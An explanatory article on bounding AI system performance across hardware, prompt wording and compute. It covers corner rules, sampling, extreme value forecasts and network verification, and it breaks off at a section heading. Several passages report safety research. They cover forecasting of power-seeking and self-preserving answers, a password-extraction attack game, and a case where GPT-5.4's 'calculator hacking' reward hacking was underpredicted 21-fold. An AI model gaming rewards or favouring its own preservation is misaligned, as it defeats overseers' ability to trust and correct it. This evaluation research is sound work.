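# Bounding the best and worst performance of AI systems as hardware, inputs and compute vary

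## What it means to bound a range of outcomes

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers and outside testers mostly measure such models with benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with known answers. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. It depends on the model and on the test conditions, such as the type of graphics processor (GPU) that ran the model, the wording of the questions, and the number of tokens the model could write before it had to answer. Bounding an AI system's performance means working out how low and how high its results can go as such conditions vary.

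A tester might run one model on three types of GPU, with ten wordings of the same exam and four token budgets between 500 and 8,000 tokens. That makes 3 × 10 × 4 = 120 ways to run the exam. The tester has the resources for only twelve, and the twelve scores fall between 61% and 74%. The tester can't tell from these scores alone whether any of the other 108 would fall outside that range. To determine that, the tester has to know or assume something about how the GPU, wording and budget affect the score.

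### Conditions, outcomes and ranges

A condition is anything that can vary while the task stays the same, such as the GPU type, the wording or the token budget. The outcome is the quantity the tester measures, in this case the exam score. Here x is one full setting of the conditions, X is the set of settings under consideration, and f(x) is the outcome at x. The true range is the interval from the worst to the best value of f over X. A bound is a value that the outcome is proved or estimated not to pass anywhere in X, and a bracket is a pair of lower and upper bounds. The observed range runs from the worst to the best outcome among the settings the tester tried, which is 61% to 74% in the example. The true range always contains the observed range, and a valid bracket contains the true range.

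Some of the most important conditions are amounts of computation. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build the model. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses on a task. Testers often count inference compute in tokens, so a token budget caps it.

A range means little without the set X of conditions it covers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) varied the prompt but ran every model on one type of GPU, with the same 500 questions per dataset and with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the token it scores highest. Its results give an observed range over wordings on that type of GPU, but don't show what the range would be on others. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, except in the variant that changed the answer format, where the limit was 256, so a gap between that variant and the others could come from the wording or from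 the limit.

If X is finite and small, a tester can measure all of it. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026) does this for running time, reporting all 64 combinations of two models, four batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together), two input lengths, two output limits and two decoding methods. Even there the observed range was not quite the true one, because running time also depended on the launch of the program. Repeated calls within one launch varied by a median of 0.27% of the mean, but separate launches varied by 3.20%, and a few configurations by up to 20%. Full tables also quickly come to require a lot of compute. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), testing models of two billion parameters took roughly 11,000 GPU hours, most of them for one Norwegian benchmark with many prompts, formulations and decoding strategies.

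### One answer and an average of many

The range of a single answer and the range of an average score can differ a great deal. Let aᵢ(x) be 1 if the model answers question i correctly at setting x and 0 if it does not, and let A(x) be the average over N questions. Then, for every x,

(1/N) Σᵢ min aᵢ ≤ A(x) ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ max aᵢ,

where each minimum and maximum runs over all of X. The outer values can be far too wide, because the questions need not reach their worst cases at the same setting. Suppose an exam has two questions, and the model gets only question 1 right on one GPU and only question 2 right on another. Each answer ranges over everything possible, from wrong to right, while the average is 50% on both machines.

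If at most k of N answers change between two settings, the average right-or-wrong score moves by at most k/N. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two GPU types and found that separate launches agreed on 385 of 388 items in one experiment and on all 11,900 in another. The three disagreements could shift the first experiment's score by at most 0.77 percentage points, and by less if some of them offset each other. This bound applies only to the average, so the score on any one of those three items could still change from right to wrong.

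### Proved bounds and probabilistic bounds

A proved bound holds at every setting in X if its assumptions hold. A probabilistic bound allows exceptions and is stated with two numbers, which Weis, Maggio and colleagues (2026) call risk and confidence in *Evaluating Risk and Confidence in Performance Bounds of Configuration Sampling Strategies*. Risk is the share of settings that are worse than the worst one observed, and confidence is the probability that the risk is no larger than the stated figure. In their worked example, 100 settings have outcomes from 1 to 100, where 100 is the worst. Five random samples of six settings each have observed worst cases of 99, 73, 80, 83 and 60. The last sample misses 40 worse settings. Random sampling can keep the risk small with a stated confidence, but it cannot rule out a bad setting among those not sampled.

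Measurements also support only one side of each bound. A score of 61% means that the worst case is 61% or lower, but it doesn't set a floor. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, shows the error that results from treating the worst case found as a floor. A machine works only if both of its components do. Engineers test one component six times and the other eight times, without a failure, and want a reliability figure that the machine exceeds with 90% confidence. The correct figure is the lowest reliability still compatible with the tests, about 0.681. A search that stops early might find only that component reliabilities of 0.85 each are also compatible, and report 0.85² = 0.7225. But a machine with component reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 has a true reliability of 0.72, and it passes all fourteen tests about 11.3% of the time. The reported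 floor is then too high, so the actual confidence is at most 88.7%.

So the hard part of a bracket is the statement about settings that nobody measured. That takes structure.

### Monotone outcomes: two corners are enough

An outcome is monotone in a condition if raising the condition never lowers the outcome, or never raises it. Suppose the outcome is monotone in all d conditions, and that condition i runs from aᵢ to bᵢ. Where raising a condition lowers the outcome, reverse its scale, so that up is always better. Then

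f(a₁, …, a_d) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b₁, …, b_d)

for every setting x. To see why, start at any x and raise the first condition to its top value. The outcome does not fall. Raise the second, then the third, and so on until every condition is at the top; the outcome has not fallen at any step, so f(x) is at most the value at the top corner. The same walk downwards gives the lower bound. Two measurements bracket the whole box, however many conditions there are, and the bracket is exact because the outcome reaches both ends. A box with six conditions has 64 corners, and only two opposite ones matter.

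If the outcome has a formula, its derivatives show whether the rule applies. *How to Use Monotonicity in Interval Computations* gives the function (x₁² + 1)(x₂ − 1), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 2. Its derivative in x₂ is x₁² + 1, which is always positive, so the largest value lies at x₂ = 2 and the smallest at x₂ = 0. The derivative in x₁ changes sign, so x₁ needs another method, but it is now the only variable left. The range is −2 to 2.

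Monotonicity also lets one measurement cover a whole region. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) describes how engineers use this in industrial safety analysis. Suppose higher values of two conditions, each on a scale from 0 to 1, can only help a system. If it fails at (0.4, 0.5), it fails at every setting that is lower in both, an area of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If it passes at (0.7, 0.6), it passes at every setting that is higher in both, an area of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. These two tests prove that the system fails in between 20% and 88% of the square, and further tests narrow that range. Li's method combines the corner rule with a search. It divides the possible component reliabilities into boxes and takes a lower bound from the bottom corner of each. It then discards boxes that cannot contain the minimum and splits the others. The smallest remaining lower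 bound is a valid floor whenever the computation stops. On four test problems, the floor and the ceiling came within 0.00001 of each other.

No such formula exists for a benchmark score. The idea that the score rises with the token budget or training compute is an empirical assumption, and a doubtful one, since test error can rise and then fall again as a model grows (researchers call this double descent). When the assumption is false, bounds computed from the corners can be badly wrong. *Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals* (2007) gives the example of x(x − 1) on the interval from 0 to 1. The function equals 0 at both endpoints, which suggests a constant outcome, but it falls to −0.25 in the middle.

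Language models show the same pattern. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one fixed prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of 8 gave a different output from the prompt run alone, diverging at token 58. A tester who had tried only the smallest and largest batches would have seen no effect of batch size. Testing only the endpoints of a range can therefore miss differences that occur between them, although one prompt is not enough to establish how often this happens.

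### Limited slope: a grid is enough, at a price

A weaker assumption is that the outcome cannot change too fast. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the settings. Take that distance to be the largest change in any single condition, and put every condition on a scale from 0 to 1. If L = 4, moving the conditions by a hundredth of their scales changes the outcome by at most 0.04.

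Suppose a condition is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the outcome changes by at most L times any change in the condition. A tester divides the range into p equal pieces and measures at the middle of each. Every setting is then within 1/(2p) of a measured one, so its outcome is within L/(2p) of a measured outcome. To keep that difference within a tolerance ε, the tester needs p ≥ L/(2ε). With L = 4 and ε = 0.05, or five percentage points of accuracy, that is 40 measurements. If the lowest and highest measured scores are 61% and 74%, every score across the range lies between 56% and 79%.

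A grid that tests p values of each of n conditions needs pⁿ points. With 40 values per condition, two conditions need 1,600 points and six need about 4.1 billion. At one minute per measurement, the six-condition grid would take about 68 million GPU hours.

Choosing the points more cleverly does not help in the worst case. *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (Nesterov, 2012) proves that any method needs at least (L/2ε)ⁿ measurements to guarantee the tolerance for every function with that slope limit. If every measurement returns 0 and there are fewer than pⁿ of them, at least one cell of the grid contains no measured point, and the function could have a dip of depth L/(2p) there without contradicting any measurement or breaking the slope limit.

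Many functions are kinder than the worst case. If one region scores far below the best value found, a few measurements there show that it cannot hide the maximum. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, prove that the number of measurements needed to find a near-best point and certify it is roughly proportional to

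∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ,

with the integral over all settings of the d conditions. For one condition and ε = 0.05, the integral is 20 if f is constant and about 3 if f falls steadily by 1 across the interval. Flat functions are thus the expensive ones. On a constant function the first measurement already finds the maximum, but certifying it takes nearly the full grid, because a bump could sit between any two points. This is awkward for anyone who wants to show that an AI system is robust: the less its score really depends on the conditions, the more measurements the proof takes.

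Choosing the constant L is also difficult. Bachoc and colleagues assume a known upper limit on the slope, but note that the smallest valid limit is rarely known in practice. Measured differences show only that the slope is at least that steep somewhere, so they can't establish an upper limit. If the score for a single right-or-wrong answer changes along a continuous condition, it jumps between 0 and 1, so its slope has no finite limit. An average over many questions moves in smaller steps and comes closer to satisfying the assumption. Some conditions also have no natural scale. There is no midpoint between two GPU types, and the distance between two wordings depends on how it is defined.

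### With neither property

Without an assumption such as monotonicity or a slope limit, no finite number of measurements can establish anything certain about an untested setting. Sidford (2020) proves this in *Introduction to Optimization Theory* for a function on the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose the function equals 1 everywhere except at one point z, where it equals 0. If a tester takes K measurements and gets 1 each time, infinitely many positions for z remain possible, and whichever point the tester names as the minimum is wrong for nearly all of them. This is true however large K is. Törn adds a practical consequence in *Global Optimization*: without extra assumptions, there is no way to judge how good a search's best result is when the search stops.

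### When more processors take longer

Performance does not always improve monotonically with resources. The mathematician R. L. Graham showed in the 1960s that adding processors or shortening tasks can slow a computation down, even under a very ordinary rule for sharing out work.

The slides *Scheduling Anomalies* work through an example with nine tasks that take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 units of time. Task 9 cannot start until task 1 is finished, and tasks 5 to 8 cannot start until task 4 is finished. The tasks are listed in numerical order, and each free processor takes the first task on the list that is ready.

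With three processors, tasks 1, 2 and 3 start at once. At time 2, task 4 starts and one processor is idle because no other task can start yet. At time 3, task 1 ends, and because tasks 5 to 8 still cannot start, its processor starts the long task 9, which runs until time 12. The other two processors also finish tasks 5 to 8 at time 12, so the total time is 12.

With four processors, task 4 starts at time 0 and ends at 2, so tasks 5, 6 and 7 start early. At time 3 the processor that ran task 1 takes task 8, which is ready and comes before task 9 on the list. Task 9 has to wait until time 6, and the whole job ends at 15. Shortening every task by one unit causes a similar delay on three processors. Tasks 1 and 4 both end at time 2, tasks 5, 6 and 7 take all three processors, and task 9 runs from 5 to 13. Making both changes together brings the total back to 12.

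| Finishing time | Original tasks | Every task one unit shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Three processors | 12 | 13 |
| Four processors | 15 | 12 |

Someone applying the corner rule would measure the finishing time twice, once with three processors and the original tasks and once with four processors and the shorter tasks. Both measurements give 12, so they would conclude that the finishing time never changes and miss the times of 13 and 15.

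The order of the task list causes the slowdown, since moving task 9 ahead of task 8 brings the four-processor time back to 12. In *Can we design a model to identify scheduling anomalies?*, Djika, Plantec and colleagues collected 29 cases of such anomalies from 13 publications and sorted them into ten types, including those caused by more processors, faster processors and shorter tasks.

A bracket is still possible, because the damage has a limit. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, compared an old schedule that takes time ω on n processors with a changed one that takes ω′ on n′ processors. The changed schedule may use any list, its tasks may be shorter but not longer, and it may drop waiting rules but not add any. Then

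ω′/ω ≤ 1 + (n − 1)/n′.

The proof bounds the total idle time in the changed schedule. That schedule contains a chain of tasks, each waiting for the one before, such that whenever any processor is idle, another is working on the chain. At most n′ − 1 processors are therefore idle at once. The chain takes at most ω, because the old schedule also had to run its tasks in order, and each took at least as long. Total idle time is therefore at most (n′ − 1)ω. Total work is at most nω, since n processors completed it in time ω. Work and idle time together fill n′ processors for a time ω′, so n′ω′ ≤ nω + (n′ − 1)ω, and dividing by n′ω gives the bound.

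For the move from three processors to four, the ratio is at most 1 + 2/4 = 1.5. The measured three-processor schedule takes 12 units, so the original tasks finish on four processors by time 18, whatever order the list puts them in. They cannot finish before time 12, because task 9 follows task 1 and the two together take 12 units. The actual four-processor time, 15, lies within these bounds. *Greed in Resource Scheduling* (1989) presents a linear programming method that yields tight bounds for several other problems under the same kind of list rule.

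Graham's bound cannot be improved in general. He constructed cases that come arbitrarily close to it by changing only one of the list, the task lengths, the waiting rules and the number of processors. When the number of processors stays at n, the bound is 2 − 1/n, so with many processors a change that looks harmless can nearly double the finishing time.

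## Estimating the extremes from a sample of conditions

Graham could bound how much a scheduling change would hurt performance because he knew the rule by which processors pick up tasks. Testers of AI systems rarely know as much about how the wording, the GPU or the token budget affects a score. They can still learn something about untested settings by testing a random sample, which is unlikely to miss every member of a large group of bad settings.

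### What N random settings show

Suppose a tester draws N settings independently, with every setting in X equally likely, and notes the worst score. Now rank all the settings from worst to best and mark off a small share e at the bottom, say the worst 1%. If more than a share e of the settings is worse than the worst one tested, every draw must have missed this bottom group. One draw misses it with probability 1 − e, and N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − e)^N. The tester therefore has confidence of at least

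1 − (1 − e)^N

that no more than a share e of the settings is worse than the worst one seen. Solving for N with e = 1% and 95% confidence gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, so the tester needs 299 settings. A handy approximation for 95% confidence is e ≈ 3/N.

A bracket has two ends, and the settings outside either end count towards the same 1%. The N tested settings cut the ranking into N + 1 stretches: one below the worst, one above the best, and the rest between neighbours. Because the draws are random, no stretch tends to be longer than any other, and the two outer stretches together have the same distribution as the first two. The first two add up to more than e only if at most one draw landed in the bottom share e, which has probability

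(1 − e)^N + N e (1 − e)^(N−1).

For e = 1%, this probability drops below 5% at N = 473. Bounding each end separately, with at most 0.5% of the settings beyond it and a 2.5% chance of error, would require N = 736.

| Share of settings that may lie outside | Samples for one end | Samples for both ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

*Samples needed for 95% confidence.*

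Both formulas are cases of scenario theory, which comes from control engineering. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) summarises Calafiore and Campi's 2006 version. An engineer wants the best design that works for every value of some uncertain quantity, but checks only N random values. The theory gives an upper bound on the probability that the design fails for a newly drawn value. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) sets out the general theorem for convex problems, in which the required sample grows with the number of quantities the engineer can adjust. A floor under the scores counts as one such quantity, while a bracket counts as two because it has both a floor and a ceiling.

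The formulas depend on neither the number of settings in X nor the number of conditions, so sampling can require far fewer tests than the 4.1 billion grid points needed for six conditions under a slope limit. But the result is also much weaker. In the earlier example of 120 ways to run an exam, suppose the tester chose the twelve tested settings at random. With 95% confidence, at most 22% of the settings, or 26 of them, score below the lowest observed score of 61%. At the same confidence level, at most 34%, or 40 settings, score outside the observed range.

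The formulas also limit only how many settings lie outside the bracket, not how far outside they lie. Suppose one setting in a thousand triggers a software fault and scores zero, while all the others score between 61% and 74%. A sample of 299 misses the fault with probability 0.999^299, about 74%. The tester then correctly reports that at most 1% of settings score below roughly 61%, without knowing that the worst score is zero.

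### Random sampling against cleverer choices

Weis and colleagues checked the formula on seven configurable programs, including the file archiver 7-Zip, the database BerkeleyDB and the compiler LLVM. The programs had between 1,024 and 193,536 configurations each, and measurements of every valid configuration had already been published, so they could calculate the exact risk of each sample (the posterior risk). They repeated each random strategy 100 times and compared how often the risk stayed within a given limit (the posterior confidence) with the confidence calculated from the formula.

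They tested five ways of choosing configurations:

- Uniform random sampling gives every valid configuration the same chance.
- Distance-based sampling spreads the choices over configurations with few, some and many options switched on.
- Plain solver sampling takes whatever valid configurations a constraint solver happens to return.
- 2-wise sampling covers every pair of options at least once.
- Statistical recursive search starts from a random sample, looks for options with a significant effect on performance, fixes those options and samples again in the smaller space that remains.

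Weis and colleagues report their results as an index relative to the formula. Converting the index back gives the average share of configurations that were worse than the worst one found. For 300 random draws, the formula gives a share of 1/301, or 0.33%.

| Program | Uniform random | Distance-based | Plain solver | Recursive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-Zip | 0.35% | 0.53% | 3.30% | 0.20% |
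| BerkeleyDB | 0.34% | 0.44% | 0.78% | 0.07% |
| Dune | 0.29% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 0.19% |
| Hipacc | 0.40% | 0.07% | 0.22% | 0.09% |
| JavaGC | 0.32% | 0.32% | 2.35% | 0.20% |
| LLVM | 0.20% | 0.09% | 0.12% | 0.18% |
| Polly | 0.35% | 0.34% | 23.08% | 0.27% |

*Average share of configurations worse than the worst one found, with 300 samples.*

Random sampling stayed close to the formula except on LLVM, where it did better, probably in part because 300 different configurations are 29% of LLVM's total. Recursive search did better than random sampling on all seven programs, though with only ten samples it fell slightly short of the formula on five of them. The solver was the most worrying method. On Polly, a code optimizer, almost a quarter of the configurations were worse than the worst one the solver found, and it still fell short of the formula with 2,100 samples. Solvers return valid configurations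 but don't spread them evenly, so even a large sample can come from a small part of the configuration space.

2-wise sampling, which covers every pair of options, tests a fixed number of configurations for each program. On BerkeleyDB it tested 97, and 5.2% of configurations performed worse than the worst one it found. The expected share for 97 random draws is 1.0%, so covering every pair doesn't guarantee that few configurations will be worse than the worst one found.

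These are ordinary programs, and the outcome is their performance rather than the quality of an answer. The formula still applies to AI systems because it requires no assumptions about the program. Recursive search may not work as well on them. It works when individual options push performance steadily in one direction, but batch size did not affect Qwen3-8B that way, since only the batch of 8 changed the output.

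Some AI conditions, such as the wording of a question, are also harder to draw at random than GPU types or token budgets, because nobody can list all the possibilities. If a tester draws wordings from a program that generates them, the result applies only to that program's wordings (the later section on rewording covers accuracy under the worst of many). Noise increases the number of measurements needed. Weis and colleagues suggest measuring each configuration repeatedly if its score varies between launches, then applying the same formula to the repeats to get a worst case for that configuration. When they added 1% random noise to their data, the comparison between strategies hardly changed.

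A tester who can take more than 299 measurements can first test 299 random settings and then search for bad ones by any method that seems promising. The search can only lower the worst score found, so the original guarantee still holds.

### Extrapolating beyond the worst case seen

To estimate how bad the missing cases are, a tester has to assume something about the tail of the distribution, meaning its most extreme outcomes. Extreme value theory supplies the usual assumption. Averages of many independent draws tend towards the normal distribution, and in a similar way, under mild conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends towards one family of distributions. Values above a high threshold u then follow an approximate formula. For running times T, where high is bad,

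P(T > u + t) ≈ q (1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where q is the share of runs above the threshold, σ sets the scale of the tail, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets its shape. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite worst case. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. If ξ is positive, it falls off more slowly, and from ξ = 1 upwards even the average is infinite.

The level that one run in m exceeds is

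u + (σ/ξ)((mq)^ξ − 1),

or u + σ ln(mq) when ξ is zero. Suppose 1% of runs take more than 10 seconds, and σ is 1 second. The level for one run in 10,000 is then 11.8 seconds if ξ = −0.5, 14.6 seconds if ξ = 0, and 28 seconds if ξ = 0.5. The tester has to estimate ξ from the few runs above the threshold. Lowering the threshold gives more data, but lets in ordinary runs that say little about the tail.

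Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan (2024), in *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, made an early attempt to apply this to machine learning. They predicted the longest time a learning algorithm would take to finish training, or a small neural network would take to stabilize a physical system such as a pendulum. For linear classifiers, they compared their forecasts with a simpler rule, which accepts the worst time seen once enough consecutive samples have not exceeded it. Their forecasts were closer to the true worst time in 25 of 30 cases (83%). However, they were still too low in 22 of the 30, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

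For four other training algorithms, the actual worst time fell inside the 95% confidence interval in 57% of the predictions, and for three neural controllers in 75%. Both rates are well below the nominal 95%. The worst miss was for logistic regression, a standard classifier. The predicted worst time over 1,000 runs was 11.4 seconds, with an interval from 10.9 to 11.8, but the observed worst time was 26.8 seconds. The fitted ξ was 0.9, close to the value at which the average becomes infinite. For 10,000 runs, the interval contained 26.8 seconds only because it was much wider, from 10.6 to 30.2. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan conclude that the method becomes more accurate over longer horizons, but some of the apparent improvement may be due to wider intervals.

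### Forecasting rare behaviours of language models

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied extreme value theory to this gap. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can give a harmless answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. The researchers call the probability p of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Developers can measure p, or compute it from the model's token probabilities, even when no harmful answer has appeared, so a test with no failures still shows which queries came closest to producing one.

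The method converts each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. The straight line corresponds to the case ξ = 0. Extending it gives the elicitation probability p that one query in n should exceed. Along the line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the top query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for the top query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the top query in 100,000.

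Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely four models were to give a particular harmful answer. They forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries by fitting a line to the top ten scores in samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when samples of 900 queries were used to forecast the highest among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

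The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. So the typical forecast is useful, but a developer can't tell from the forecast alone whether it is one of the bad ones.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions as its standing instructions varied. Their forecasts of the highest probabilities were off by only 0.05 on average. All of these tests drew the sample and the larger "deployment" set from the same source.

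### When the tail has a separate cause

If the sample misses the fault that sets one score in a thousand to zero, the tester can fit the tail of the other scores perfectly and still get the worst case wrong, because those scores give no information about the fault. Collecting more data from the ordinary settings or fitting a better curve won't correct the error.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this problem for the method of Jones and colleagues. They split the forecast error into

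error = noise + curvature − missed cause,

plus a small remainder. The noise comes from the luck of the sample, and usually pushes the forecast slightly too high. The curvature term appears when the tail is not a straight line on the chosen scale, and can push either way. The last term appears when the larger set contains a rare, high-risk kind of input that the sample lacks, and it always pushes the forecast too low.

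One of Schwarzer and Niekum's two main experiments was a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while the larger set of 891 usually contains at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum built this case to make the forecast fail, but they also tested real prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that were labeled "toxic". For these prompts, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was again too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

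One proposal is to train the model until its tail is easy to extrapolate, instead of changing the forecasting method. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and by a factor of 14 in the other main experiment, where a program steers through a grid with rare traps. The training needs safeguards, because a model can also become predictable by getting worse. In a version without the main safeguard, the forecast error fell while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

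Testers can also search for rare failures and still estimate how rare they are. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for one query at a time. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and weights each answer by how likely the real model is to produce it relative to the unsafe version. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

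In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate in stages how often prompts cause extreme responses. They draw random prompts and keep those with the most severe responses, which sets a severity threshold. They then make random changes to these prompts, accepting only changes that keep the severity above the threshold, and repeat the process with a higher threshold. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, and half of those left after three stages reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long responses.

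Both methods can make rare failures much easier to measure. They can still miss failures with a separate cause if the unsafe model doesn't produce them, or if no gradual path leads to them from the prompts in the first sample. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that deliberately producing many severe failures can itself be dangerous.

### When conditions in use differ from those sampled

Every probability in this section depends on how the tester drew the sample. Eshra and colleagues generated prompts with a mathematical procedure that strings tokens together. Their estimates changed substantially when they used a different language model to construct the prompts, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in actual use. The scenario formula has the same limit. If a tester samples each GPU type equally often but nearly all users have the same type, the "1% of settings" could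 account for most of the use. A later section gives bounds for cases where the sampled conditions are known to differ only slightly from those in actual use.

Extrapolation is especially sensitive to such differences. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew their samples only from the mildest family of password attacks and the larger sets from the other families, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures of distance and still differ by any amount far enough out in the tail.

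The obvious remedy is to sample from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, compared them with the rates in actual traffic. Where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its rate forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

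Sample size also limits such direct counts. A developer needs to sample about 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning credit in training without doing the task as intended). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, higher by a factor of 21. Most of the error remained when they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own deployment instead of older ones. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including the tools that the model could use. They estimate that with a perfect match, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

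## Proving bounds for small changes to an input

A random sample can show that bad settings are rare, but that doesn't protect a system from someone searching for one. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a neural network give a different answer. For an image classifier, changing a few well-chosen pixels can be enough. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, count about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from an image of 28 × 28 pixels, and each choice allows many new values for those pixels. A test of thousands of random changes may therefore miss one that changes the answer.

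However, the developer knows the network's complete formula. Verification uses that formula to prove a bound for all inputs near a given one, including untested ones.

### The verification problem

Suppose the pixels of an image x₀ have values from 0 to 1, and an attacker may change each value by at most ε. Common choices for ε are 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Let m(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The answer is safe from this attacker if

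min m(x) > 0, over all x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove bounds on a network's output under small changes to an input. A sound verifier never accepts a false claim, and a complete one settles every case if it has enough time. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) explains that complete methods find the exact minimum and maximum of the network's output, while incomplete methods compute a wider range that contains both. Incomplete methods are faster, but on large networks their ranges can become too wide to be useful.

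### Interval arithmetic and linear bounds

A network computes its output in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes it through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Two such neurons are enough to show how verifiers work:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

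If x is negative, the second term is 0 and f(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. If x is positive, f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range is therefore 0 to 1.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does ReLU(x + 1), while ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The bracket for the difference therefore runs from 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2. It is valid but three times as wide as the true range, because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 in the first term and at most 0 in the second. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer.

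Linear relaxation keeps the connection to x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe the usual choice of lines. If a neuron's input runs from l to u without changing sign, ReLU is itself a straight line there and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, then

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

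where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. For ReLU(x), l = −1 and u = 1, which makes the upper line (x + 1)/2. Subtracting the upper line gives a lower bound on f, and subtracting the lower line gives an upper bound:

(x + 1)/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x.

The left side is never below 0 on this interval, and the right side never exceeds 2 − α. With α = 0, the lower line is 0 and the bracket is 0 to 2. With α = 1, the lower line is x and the bracket is 0 to 1, which is the true range. Every value of α gives a valid bracket, so a verifier can adjust α to look for a narrower one. In a real network, the verifier adjusts the lines of many neurons together, using the same kind of gradual optimization that trains networks.

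For most networks, no choice of such lines gives the exact range. Bounds that involve several neurons at once are tighter but take longer to compute. Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a few selected neurons. On classifiers of handwritten digits, this let the verifier Marabou solve 49% more problems in 17% less time.

### Branch and bound

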